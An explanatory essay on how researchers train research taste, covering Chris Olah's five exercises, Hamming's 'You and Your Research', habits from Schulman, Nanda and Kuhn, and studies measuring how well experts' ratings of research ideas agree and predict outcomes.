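# Chris Olah's Research Taste Exercises and How to Train Research Taste

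## What is research taste, and what exercises did Chris Olah propose?

Research taste is the ability to choose good problems to work on. Any field has far more open questions than its scientists can study, and they have to choose among them before knowing which will matter or which can be solved. The phrase seems fairly new. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the machine learning blogger agarriga reports that the earliest use found in a quick search was a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu. The blogger had learned the term from a short essay by Chris Olah.

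Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic and works on mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. He dropped out of the University of Toronto and has no degree. He took a $100,000 fellowship from the investor Peter Thiel, then did research at Google Brain and OpenAI. Jay (2026) profiles him in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*.

Olah (2021), *Research Taste Exercises*, is an essay posted on 9 January of that year. Olah labels it a rough note and warns that he might not stand by it if he thought about it more. He calls himself "hardly an expert", but believes that exercises of this kind helped improve his own taste and have helped the occasional person he mentored. He offers no other evidence, such as a comparison between people who did the exercises and people who did not.

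His definition in the note is the narrow one, choosing good problems. It grew slightly in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview for a career-advice organisation that Wiblin and Harris published on 11 August 2021. There Olah splits being a good researcher into taste and technique. Taste now takes in choosing good ways to attack a problem as well as the problem itself. Technique is skill in carrying the work out. He pictures a chemist handling vials and pipettes, and says that machine learning has its own less visible equivalents, such as training models, programming well and even being quick with a code editor. (Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses "taste" more widely still, for good judgement in all the open-ended decisions of research.)

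Technique and taste call for different training. To develop technique, Olah recommends pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together, because they learn a lot from each other that neither would think to write down. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

### Why taste is slow to learn

Testing a research idea properly requires doing the project, which often takes months. Olah thinks this is the main reason research taste is hard to develop. People improve at most things by making decisions, seeing how they turn out and learning from the results. A programmer may get feedback within a minute, but a researcher choosing problems gets it only a few times a year.

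A researcher who finishes three projects a year tests fifteen ideas in a five-year doctorate. The results are an unreliable measure of the ideas' quality, since a good idea can fail through clumsy technique or bad luck. The same researcher could write down forty ideas and ask a mentor to score them all in one afternoon, while testing that many through projects would take more than thirteen years.

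The mentor's score is proxy feedback, a quick and less reliable substitute for doing the project. Olah concedes that such feedback is generally of lower quality, but hopes to make up for it with orders of magnitude more of it. Whether that works depends on the kind of mistakes the mentor makes. Suppose the mentor can tell a good idea from a bad one 65% of the time (an invented figure), where guessing would give 50%. Forty ratings then contain about 26 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If the wrong ones are random, a student who looks for patterns across the whole list will mostly find true patterns. But if the mentor underrates anything that needs new equipment, many of the 14 mistakes will reflect that bias, and another forty ratings will only reinforce it in the student. More feedback averages out random errors but doesn't correct bias, and each of Olah's exercises has some bias of its own.

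### The five exercises

Olah told 80,000 Hours that the most useful exercise is probably for a researcher to write down a list of ideas and have a mentor they respect rate each one from 1 to 10. Where the two disagree, the researcher thinks it over and then discusses it with the mentor. For example, a doctoral student in interpretability might write the following list, score it privately, and then show it to a supervisor.

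| Idea | Student | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a published analysis on a larger model | 5 | 6 |
| Build a tool for browsing a network's neurons | 4 | 8 |
| Prove how many concepts a network of a given size can store | 9 | 4 |
| Find out why a model that adds correctly cannot subtract | 7 | 7 |
| Check whether explanations of neurons survive further training | 6 | 5 |

The averages are nearly the same, 6.2 and 6.0, and the scores for three of the ideas are within a point of each other. The student can learn almost all they need from discussing the tool and the proof, which the two people rank in opposite order. The mentor might explain that the proof needs assumptions no real network satisfies, and that several nearby groups would use a browsing tool every day. Unlike a score alone, these reasons help the student judge ideas that aren't on the list, because they can ask whether any theorem's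 assumptions hold in practice and who would use any tool. If the student still disagrees, Olah suggests that they might do the experiment, which here could mean checking the assumptions on a very small network.

A student may get better at predicting the mentor without getting better at predicting research. The mentor's scores may also be too generous. Olah admits that he struggles to give negative feedback and has to push himself to do it when he manages people. Even sound criticism does not always persuade people at first. When Olah was young, he had great hopes for 3D printing and designed a printable vacuum cleaner. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told him that this did not seem like a very good idea, though he was learning useful skills. Olah now agrees that the work was not very useful, but the remark probably annoyed him a little for a few years. Christian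 Szegedy and Sergey Gorbunov, two readers whose replies Olah appended to the note, think researchers should listen to mentors much less.

Other people's projects provide better evidence because they produce results rather than opinions, and the researcher doesn't have to do the work. Anyone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and other people will eventually try some of the rest. Olah's second exercise is to notice when this happens and compare the results with what one expected. He grants that it can hurt to see someone else publish one's idea. The evidence is also skewed, because failed attempts often go unpublished and a researcher who follows the literature will see mainly the ideas that worked. Another team may also have had better technique, or have tried a slightly different idea. And without a written prediction, it is easy to believe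 afterwards that one had expected the outcome all along.

For the third exercise, Olah has the learner interview researchers about why they work on their problems, how they pick them, and what their big picture of research is. PhD students often get short meetings with visitors to their laboratory and spend them pitching their own projects, but he suspects they would get more from talking about how to do research. Interviews give the learner other researchers' criteria, which papers rarely reveal, but don't evaluate the learner's own ideas. Olah observes later in the note that researchers often start on a problem through circumstance rather than a considered decision, so the reasons they give an interviewer may be ones they found afterwards. They may also be unable to explain their criteria. agarriga describes taste as tacit knowledge that shows itself as a reflex of excitement or scepticism,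 sometimes with a faster heartbeat, and doubts that anyone can pass it on effectively without direct experience.

Olah's fourth suggestion is to read books about the history of science and ask why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. He recommends Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, one of his favourite books. History lets readers see how research directions turned out over decades, which no mentor can offer. But historians write mostly about neglected directions that succeeded, and seldom about the people who backed directions that deserved neglect. Someone who reads only about the successes may conclude that stubbornness against the consensus is a mark of good taste. Readers can avoid part of this problem by stopping before the outcome, guessing it, and then reading on.

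The last exercise turns the scrutiny on the learner and on the people around them. Olah points out that a researcher's taste owes a great deal to their collaborators and adviser, and he gives a set of questions:

- In what ways has your taste, or your community's, been wrong over the last few years?
- Is there a neighbouring school with different taste, and what is the strongest version of its view?
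- Where might your community be wrong, even if you are not confident that it is?
- What are the goals behind your taste, and do the problems you find interesting serve them?

This is the only one of the five exercises aimed directly at shared bias, which a mentor from the same group would pass on. agarriga gives an example of what it might prevent. He spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods that attach probabilities to a model's parameters, because he was drawn to the mathematics. By the end he understood why, in his view, it would never work. He felt that the professors and experienced postdocs around him must have known and had not told him. Talking to the strongest critics outside the group might have taught him this sooner.

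Olah told 80,000 Hours that he thinks of research as a market. A researcher can speed up work that everybody already agrees is important, which Olah considers valuable, or try to beat the market by finding something that most of the community underrates. He mostly tries to do the second, and his big bet was that people could genuinely understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. A mentor who shares the community's opinion would presumably give such a bet a low score.

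Self-examination has no outside check, and the answers can remain unsettled, as they have in Olah's own field. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, whom Olah thanks in the note for discussing the exercises, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, himself included, had misread the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He now thinks that researchers can study neurons directly and that the outlook may be far better than he had feared. Others have moved away from the ambition of understanding networks completely. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described how their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems more directly tied to making advanced AI go well. Anthropic's team made a similar shift, which Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability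 team priorities update*, explains mainly by the growing need to catch and investigate misbehaviour in present-day models. That shift reflects the team's near-term needs and does not show that the old problems were badly chosen. Someone doing the exercise therefore can't judge a community's taste just by whether it changed direction.

### Failure modes and readers' suggestions

Olah also lists three ways taste goes wrong, each with a possible remedy. One is that people get attached to a research direction and cannot give it up because of the effort they have put into it. He suggests they set aside a week or two, list the other directions that look most promising, and ask what they would choose if they were starting over. They can repeat this every year or two.

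Others have too little first-hand knowledge of the field. They look for the perfect problem or a brilliant insight before doing any of the work, and Olah replies that nobody can have taste in a vacuum. He suggests helping with someone else's project, which teaches a lot without a long commitment and should be less stressful than leading one. Short projects of one's own also work. The exercises are therefore less useful to a newcomer who has never trained a model, who can collect forty ratings in an afternoon but have little idea what to make of the mentor's reasons.

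The remaining failure is an environment that doesn't fit the researcher. Olah sometimes meets PhD students who bend their interests into something their adviser will accept, and he thinks the resulting ideas, though good compromises, make poor research. Worse, the students don't get to practise choosing problems. They can move to a group that suits them, or adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to choose good problems within them. Olah generally favours moving once someone has found something they are actively excited about. He did this himself when he wanted to build a team around his own approach to interpretability. He and his managers agreed that Google, where he worked, was probably not the best place for it, and he left to found one at OpenAI.

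The note ends with suggestions from readers on Twitter. Olah remarks that many of them are ways of using good taste rather than building it, but Preetum Nakkiran's does both. Before committing more than a month to anything, Nakkiran writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what he expects to find, with some initial evidence, and then gets feedback. The proposal draws criticism while it is still easy to act on, and it leaves a dated prediction. When the project ends, the researcher can see which of the three judgements was wrong, and so learns more from each of the few real tests of taste in a year.

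Rachel Prudden's quick test is to imagine that another group has just published the paper you have in mind and ask whether you would be excited to read it. Olah thinks this is a pretty good heuristic. It keeps the pleasure of being the author from influencing your judgment, though readers can be excited by a paper because its topic is fashionable as well as because it is good. Arthur Allshire asks what is holding a field back. His example is reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Many researchers there make small changes to the algorithms, but he thinks the biggest gains have come from better simulators. Boaz Barak looks for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if the result will not sound impressive.

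### Hamming on important problems

Much of this advice has a precedent in a talk that the mathematician Richard Hamming gave on 7 March 1986 to some 200 people at Bell Communications Research. In the talk, *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), he tried to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions. His method was close to Olah's third and fourth exercises. At Los Alamos during the war, and for thirty years at Bell Labs, he watched eminent scientists, asked them how they had come to do what they did, and read biographies.

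In the best-known passage, Hamming joined the chemists' table at lunch at Bell Labs and asked what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important. After that he had to find somewhere else to eat. In the autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the remark all summer. McCall later became head of his department and a member of the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. This is thin evidence, because it is a single case and McCall also told Hamming that he had not changed his research.

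In the talk, Hamming says that what makes a problem important is "that you have a reasonable attack". Large consequences also matter to him, but only when there is a feasible approach. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Hamming doesn't consider these problems important, because nobody has a way to begin. Olah includes the same two parts in the interview when he talks about good problems and good avenues to attack them.

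This means a problem can become important overnight, when somebody invents a method for attacking it. Hamming says that most great scientists therefore keep 10 to 20 major problems in mind that they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. Olah did something similar when his colleague Alex Mordvintsev showed the first DeepDream results, which were hallucinatory pictures made by altering an image until chosen parts of a network responded strongly. Olah had long wanted to know what went on inside such networks, and DeepDream was a way to look, so he abandoned his other projects to join in.

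To keep his own list fresh, Hamming reserved Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for what he called great thoughts, such as how computers would change science. He also wanted researchers to change fields about every seven years, a much more drastic remedy for attachment than Olah's week or two of reflection. Olah worries about people who know too little to choose, while Hamming also saw a danger in reading too much. He remembered a very clever colleague who read everything in the library but never had an effect named after him. Hamming advised reading to find out what the problems are, but not looking at other people's solutions until one has thought the problem through.

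Olah's note doesn't discuss this argument, and it mentions Hamming because of a reader's joke. *The Hamming Question*, a stub page on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual short form of Hamming's challenge, which is to ask people what the most important problems in their field are and then why they aren't working on them. The reader, Andy Matuschak, who designs software for thinking and learning, proposed an "anti-Hamming question": what are the most *interesting* problems in your field, and why aren't you working on those? Olah called it a great question and added a pointer to Hamming's talk.

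The change of word fits Olah's advice, near the top of the note, against forcing oneself to work on something unexciting, even if one believes it matters more, because one will be a lot less effective. Hamming would have accepted part of this reasoning, since he thought that scientists without an emotional commitment to their problem seldom produce first-class work. But when he noticed that he had spent all week on something other than what he believed was important, he changed what he worked on. Olah would rather researchers' excitement changed first. Ideally, he writes, the problems they think most important come to be the ones that feel most exciting. He gives no exercise for reaching that point, except perhaps the last question of the fifth exercise, on whether the problems one finds interesting serve one's goals.

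## How do research mentors and engineers practise taste?

Olah doesn't say how often anyone should do his exercises. Three other accounts describe habits for an ordinary working week, and all three involve writing things down and returning to them later. John Schulman (2020), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote the oldest, *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, in December 2017 for the company's fellowship programme and posted it in 2020. Neel Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, writes as a mentor to new interpretability researchers. Ben Kuhn (2025), in *Impact, agency, and taste*, asks what distinguishes the colleagues at Anthropic, both engineers and researchers, who have done the best work.

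### Working towards a goal

Schulman uses "taste" in Olah's narrow sense and ranks the choice of problem above technical skill. He thinks some exceptionally smart, hard-working people fail to do great research mainly because they work on unimportant problems. He often sees researchers take on sensible projects that could only improve some measure slightly. He wants them to ask at the outset whether success would mean a 10% improvement or a tenfold one.

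This ranking probably depends on the reader. Kuhn thinks that in the general population, people's effectiveness depends mainly on technical ability. Anthropic hires only people with a great deal of it, so the remaining differences in effectiveness among his colleagues come more from taste and agency, by which he means initiative and persistence. Schulman's first readers were presumably a selected group too. A beginner who can't yet train a model may well gain more from learning how than from choosing better problems.

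Taste develops, in Schulman's view, as people watch which ideas prosper. Some ideas become building blocks for later work, while others are too complicated or fragile, or improve too little, for anyone to bother with. He lists four ways to speed this up:

- Read a lot of papers critically, and discuss them with people who know the subject better.
- Join a group that works on similar topics, and learn from its members' experience as well as your own.
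- Ask experienced researchers what to work on.
- Spend time alone thinking about what makes research useful, such as when theory helps and why some ideas catch on while others disappear.

Schulman's third piece of advice differs from Olah's, in which learners bring their own ideas to a mentor. Schulman sees no shame in taking the mentor's ideas, because ideas are plentiful and the skill lies in picking one and carrying it out well. As evidence for his first three pieces of advice, he points out that the biggest bursts of influential work come from a small number of groups. He thinks their members stay slightly ahead because they have more expertise around them, not because they are dramatically smarter than everyone else. But successful groups also choose their members and tend to have more money and computers, so we can't tell from the clustering how much shared taste contributes.

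Schulman distinguishes two ways of picking a project. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper about how to do something and thinks of a way to do it better. In goal-driven research, they choose something they want a machine to do for the first time and solve the problems in the way. He recommends goal-driven research to most people, because an unusual goal leads to questions that nobody else is asking. Researchers who work from the literature run a high risk of duplicating each other's projects, since they read the same papers and have similar ideas.

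Schulman's own example comes from the second half of his doctorate, when he wanted a simulated humanoid to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning. He considered two families of methods. In Q-learning, the program learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, then picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the program's behaviour directly, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than usual. Schulman explored Q-learning and concluded that it suited the task poorly. He chose policy gradients, which seemed easier to analyse mathematically and made use of his strength in optimisation.

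While Schulman was getting his first results, DeepMind presented DQN, a Q-learning program that played Atari games, and many researchers rushed to improve on it. DQN probably succeeded there partly because an Atari joystick allows at most 18 actions, so a program can compare them all, whereas a humanoid can move its joints in endlessly many ways. Schulman stayed with policy gradients. The humanoid eventually ran, and the work led to TRPO, GAE and PPO, his best-known methods. He could ignore the fashion because he had already tested the popular method against his own goal. But this is a success story, so it has the same bias as the histories Olah recommends.

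The first half of his doctorate was less tidy. His adviser, Pieter Abbeel, had set the laboratory the goal of getting robots to handle deformable objects, and Schulman began with tying knots in rope. He took up trajectory optimisation, a way of planning a robot's movements, only because the knots required it, but his work on it became the most influential product of the project. Recognising that the problem deserved serious work took taste in Nanda's wider sense, which covers decisions throughout a project.

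Schulman also warns against taking a goal too literally. There is usually an uninteresting way to make a particular robot walk, so he kept his knowledge of the robot out of the algorithm and looked for methods that would work on other problems. Small improvements are worthwhile if they add up to something larger. The 2012 paper in which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton transformed image recognition combined many small improvements, with no radically new component, and its result surprised almost everyone.

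### Keeping a record

Schulman kept a notebook through five years of graduate school and his first two at OpenAI. Each day he wrote down what he was doing, his ideas and his results, with plots and tables pasted in. Every week or two he reread the entries and condensed them into a summary of findings, insights, progress on the code and next steps. He often checked the previous summary to see whether he had followed up on everything. Rereading sometimes showed him part of a solution that he had missed at the time. After several months, he could also see whether he had been jumping between ideas without finishing any.

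Kuhn does a weekly review too, but with more attention to how he and his team think. He gives the example of a team that adds measurements to a system, learns a great deal from them, and realises it should have added them months ago. Besides being glad to have the data, the team could adopt a general rule that whenever it isn't looking at data on something important, it is probably unaware of some emergency. Kuhn says that many of the most effective people he has worked with do the most of this kind of reflection.

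Nanda recommends a research log in which the learner asks whether each success or failure came from luck, execution or judgement. The answer affects what to do next. If an experiment failed because of a bug, the learner should fix the bug and may have no reason to doubt the idea. If it failed because no possible result could have settled the question, the learner needs to design experiments differently.

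Nanda and Kuhn's main addition to Olah's list is to make explicit prediction a regular habit. In Olah's second exercise, researchers compare other people's results with their own expectations, but he doesn't tell them to record those expectations first. Schulman's entries record what happened, and he doesn't ask readers to write down what they expect either.

### Predicting before looking

Nanda breaks taste into four components. Intuition is the quick feeling that something is promising or a waste of time. A conceptual framework is knowledge that a researcher can reason with explicitly. In interpretability, this includes how language models work and what the standard techniques can reveal. A strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter, what people have already tried and what would count as new. Conviction is enough belief in a direction to get through setbacks.

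Nanda thinks people can learn much of the framework and the strategic picture by reading and talking to experts. Intuition comes slowly, through experience. Conviction is largely a matter of personality, and it causes trouble because people usually become convinced of their ideas long before their intuitions are correct. He often mentors people who start out far too attached to flawed ideas, and he finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps them a lot.

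He compares training intuition to training a neural network, which performs badly at first and needs many varied examples. Researchers get few examples, so they have to find more or learn more from each one. Doing research alone resembles reinforcement learning with very rare rewards. Asking a mentor is closer to supervised learning, in which the network gets the right answer to every example.

Nanda tells students to predict a mentor's answers so that they learn more from them. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts which the mentor will choose and why. If the mentor chooses the other, the student asks what knowledge or rule of thumb led to that choice, repeats the reasoning in their own words, and asks what they missed. Nanda calls this paraphrasing one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.

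Kuhn applies prediction to decisions of every kind. He describes taste as the quality of a person's predictive models and search heuristics, meaning how well they foresee what an option would lead to and how well they find options worth considering. One of his managers asks "what do you think will happen?" every time Kuhn wants advice, and he is surprised how often he realises something new by answering, before there is any result to check. Kuhn awards only "bonus points" for going back to the prediction later, while Nanda considers reviewing predictions for accuracy a central part of the training.

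*How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a guide Nanda last updated in September 2025, includes a simple exercise for beginners. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, and records the activity in a middle layer. Subtracting the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a list of numbers called a steering vector. The student scales this vector and adds it to the model's activity while the model responds to other prompts. A second language model then rates how happy the responses are.

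Suppose the student first writes down the average rating out of 10 that they expect at each of four strengths. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Strength | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 9 | 3 |

The student was right about strength 6 and badly wrong about 20. When they read the responses, they found that at strength 20 the model only repeated fragments of words, which the second model doesn't rate as happy. They had assumed that a stronger push always makes the text happier, but too strong a push stops the model from writing sensibly. Without the middle column, they might not have noticed their mistake.

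Next the student predicts that the mentor will suggest a larger model. Instead the mentor asks what a random vector of the same size would do. The student asks what prompted the question and repeats the answer in their own words: any disturbance might change the ratings, so the rise to 7 is evidence about happiness only if a random vector doesn't cause it too. The mentor agrees, but adds that asking the model for cheerful text might work better than steering, in which case the vector wouldn't be very useful. Experienced researchers also miss such checks. Researchers who invented one method for making models unlearn information thought it worked because its steering vector was meaningful, until others found that a random one worked just as well.

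In one afternoon the student has learned something about the model from the ratings and something about the mentor's judgement from the conversation, though only the ratings came from a test against reality.

Students without a mentor can practise on papers by reading the introduction, stopping to predict the methods and main results, and then reading on. In *ML Safety Research Advice*, GabeM suggests predicting a paper's reviews before looking them up on OpenReview, a site that publishes referees' comments for many machine learning conferences. This gives readers as many free expert opinions as they want. GabeM intends the exercise to give them a better picture of the machine learning community, and it suits that purpose better than learning which papers will matter in ten years.

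Nanda's guide is also the clearest evidence that Olah's exercises have reached interpretability mentoring. In its section on research taste exercises, Nanda credits Olah for inspiration and includes predicting a mentor's answers. Elsewhere in the guide he recommends writing down at least 20 ideas and having a mentor rate them, much as Olah does, but he tells learners to score the ideas privately before seeing the mentor's ratings. Nanda mentors in MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, though he doesn't report how many of his fellows do the exercises or whether those who do improve faster. Kuhn lists Olah's note as further reading, and Nanda (2025) links to it in *How I Think About My Research Process*.

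### From small decisions to large ones

Nanda expects tactical taste, such as judging which experiment to run next, to develop before strategic taste, such as judging which problem to work on. Feedback on a tactical decision often comes within minutes or days, while feedback on a strategic one may take months or years. Kuhn has seen the same order at work, where people usually become great at picking approaches before they become great at picking important problems. Both men are reporting impressions, but the difference in feedback time is a good reason to believe them.

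In his guide, Nanda turns this order into a programme. The learner spends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects that last one to five days each. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what they would do differently. This phase gives them between two and twenty reviews, depending on how long it lasts and how long each project takes. The learner then moves on to sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint they decide whether to continue, and by default they stop unless the project looks truly promising. They make roughly 25 to 50 such decisions in a year of sprints, compared with about three for someone who only carries out full projects.

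Beginners in this programme hardly practise choosing problems. Nanda tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. When a beginner asked how to tell whether a question breaks new ground or only confirms the obvious, he said this was a matter of research taste and recommended not caring about it at first. His advice is compatible with Schulman's ranking of problem choice as the most important skill, since the most important skill need not be learned first. But it means learners start later on the skill with the slowest feedback. They could partly make up for this by writing down how much they expect a borrowed problem to matter and checking a year or two later.

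Even a successful sprint can't settle some strategic questions. Many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate parts that people can hopefully understand. Nanda thinks the many papers on small refinements made some sense while it still seemed possible that the tool would transform the field. By September 2025 he had concluded that it was not the game-changer he had hoped for, and he discouraged newcomers from writing more of these papers, though he had been involved in some himself. A student could have spent a successful fortnight on one of these refinements without learning anything about whether the line of work would last.

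### Finding where your taste is best

Nanda defines taste broadly because he thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, so improving at one kind of decision often helps with others. His programme relies partly on this, since small decisions are meant to prepare people for large ones. But he also says that taste often translates poorly from other fields. Kuhn goes further and thinks most people's taste is specific to particular areas, which can be as narrow as designing a language model's personality. One of his own areas is knowing which blog titles will get upvotes on the forum Hacker News.

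He therefore advises people to find out where their taste is best. Many underestimate it because they expect good taste to feel like being clever. In his experience, it feels as though everyone else is mysteriously bad at something, so he suggests asking what that is. The question could mislead overconfident people, who may find everyone else incompetent at most things. Keeping a record of predictions offers some protection, because they can check whether their forecasts in that area come true more often than their colleagues' do.

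Kuhn illustrates his approach with a work trial at Anthropic in late 2022. His task was to build a custom scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on a computing cluster and when, because the default one was making researchers' work difficult. After watching the team for a week and thinking about the design, he began to worry that maintaining the scheduler would fall to people who already had too much to do. He suggested postponing the project. He says the extra burden would have made it do more harm than good to the real goal of keeping the clusters working well.

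Kuhn made a wrong prediction soon after he joined the team that ran Anthropic's models. Some colleagues proposed rewriting all of the team's code, and he was sceptical because most rewrites fail and take longer than people expect. He didn't push back very hard because he knew he had little background on the system. The rewrite took about a week and immediately made the service several times as efficient.

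Kuhn could compare his forecast about the rewrite with what happened, but nobody could measure the harm the scheduler would have done, because it never happened. People who turn down a lot of projects face this problem all the time, because they rarely see how those projects would have gone. Olah's second exercise helps, since someone elsewhere may eventually try the same idea.

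## Is a mentor's judgement good enough to learn from?

In a reader's reply included in Olah's note, Christian Szegedy objected bluntly to the first exercise. He wrote that most of his errors in research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting, or greeted with "good luck!". Sergey Gorbunov's only advice to graduate students is not to listen to their advisers, because established researchers have their own agendas and graduate school is the one place where people can fail as often as they need to. He adds that students could use this advice as a reason to reject it.

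Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's reply but warns of survivorship bias. Suppose mentors dismiss 100 ideas, the students pursue them all anyway, and ten succeed. Those ten students will remember, correctly, that their mentors were wrong. The mentors were right about the other 90 ideas, but the students who pursued those have no such story to tell. Olah also points out that people reach scientific maturity at different times. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

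Survivorship bias doesn't fully answer the objection, because a mentor who shares the community's opinions will probably also undervalue the ideas that could beat Olah's research market. Olah told 80,000 Hours that people can find such ideas if they care about something others don't, such as safety, or if they have an insight that hasn't spread. The same mentor may also rate an idea highly when several groups are about to try it anyway, even though one more researcher might bring the result forward by only a week or a month.

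A student can partly correct for this by asking the mentor for two scores, one for how valuable the result would be and one for how likely someone else is to get it soon. The student can also choose a mentor with the same unusual goals. Neither step helps when the mentor doesn't believe a new insight, and the student can't tell from a low score whether the idea is undervalued or bad.

### How often do experienced researchers agree?

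If mentors can recognise good ideas, two of them should usually prefer the same one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers and assigned four to each question. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, taking about six minutes per proposal. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

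Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about what chance would give. After discussion, the figure was 49%. It reached 68% only when the researcher giving the revised judgement was strongly confident, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons. When the confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, agreement rose to 83%, but on only 19 comparisons.

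The recorded discussions help explain the low agreement. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text accounted for another 6%, and uncertainty about how well a proposal answered the question for 5%. A conversation can clear up most of these problems. The two largest causes are more stubborn. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A student who learns to predict a mentor's view in the last group has learned what the mentor values, which may not be what the student values. (The remaining 19% had other causes.)

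Olah's exercise might produce better agreement than this. The raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so some were hardly senior enough to be mentors, and they sometimes judged work outside their specialities. The proposals had also been filtered several times, from 80 per question down to three. Nearly three quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3, and it is hard to agree on how to rank proposals that are almost equally good. A student's unfiltered list would probably contain some ideas that any two experts would reject.

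The agreement on confident judgements may partly depend on which researchers made them. Baig and colleagues used the clearest of these judgements to build a test of 92 pairs. Three of the ten researchers supplied the preferred answer for 79 of the pairs, and four supplied none. So a student can't assume that every mentor who claims to be sure will be as reliable.

Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. The best AI model they tried, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% in August 2026, and most of the others scored close to chance. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. So a student who asks a model to rate ideas should probably leave out the question that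 prompted them.

### What is a rating worth?

Agreement rates allow a rough estimate of how much a student can learn from a mentor's opinion. Suppose one of two ideas really is better, each rater picks it with probability q, and the raters make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 68% then means each rater is right 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A rate of 53% means each is right about 62% of the time.

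Information theory turns these figures into bits. One bit is what a perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides, and a coin flip provides none. An answer that is right with probability q provides

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits.

For comparison, if a researcher finishes three projects in a year, and each has a 90% chance of correctly showing whether its idea was good, the three together provide about 1.6 bits of information.

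| Source of feedback | Chance of being right | Bits each | Number needed for 1.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's first impression | 62% | 0.04 | 37 |
| Confident judgement after discussion | 80% | 0.28 | 6 |
| Finished project | 90% (assumed) | 0.53 | 3 |

The first row is uncertain because, with 370 comparisons, sampling error alone means the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 58%. Fourteen first impressions would match the three projects if the rate were 58%, but no number would be enough if it were 50%.

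Suppose a mentor rates forty ideas and the student sorts them into twenty separate pairs. If the mentor is strongly confident about a fifth of the pairs, as the researchers in the study were, those four comparisons provide about 1.1 bits, as much as two finished projects. The projects would take eight months, while rating and discussing the ideas would take a long afternoon. On these assumptions, Olah is right that proxy feedback takes far less time, but nearly all of its value comes from the few judgements the mentor is sure about. It would help if the mentor marked those, which Olah doesn't suggest.

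The calculation fails if the raters share a bias. Two mentors who both overrate elegant mathematics will often agree, and their agreement will inflate the estimate of their accuracy. The calculation also assumes that one idea really is better, which may not be true when people disagree about what matters. Someone has to carry out the ideas to find out whether the experts are right.

### Do ratings predict results?

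Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this on an unusually large scale. They randomly assigned a different idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours turning it into a short paper. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than those in the TASTE study, had produced the other 24. Reviewers scored every idea before anyone tried it, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

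| Scores out of 10 | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores fell much more afterwards. The correlations in the last column matter more for a student with a mentor. Reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost perfectly, but their scores were practically no help in telling which of those ideas would do well. The AI ideas that most excited reviewers at first tended to be rated less exciting than the rest after people tried them, with a correlation of −0.32.

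These correlations are imprecise. With only 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The final scores are opinions too, and noise in them would make any real relationship look weaker. The ideas also covered only new ways of prompting language models. But the results don't support the hope that an expert's quick score is much help in predicting how a project will turn out.

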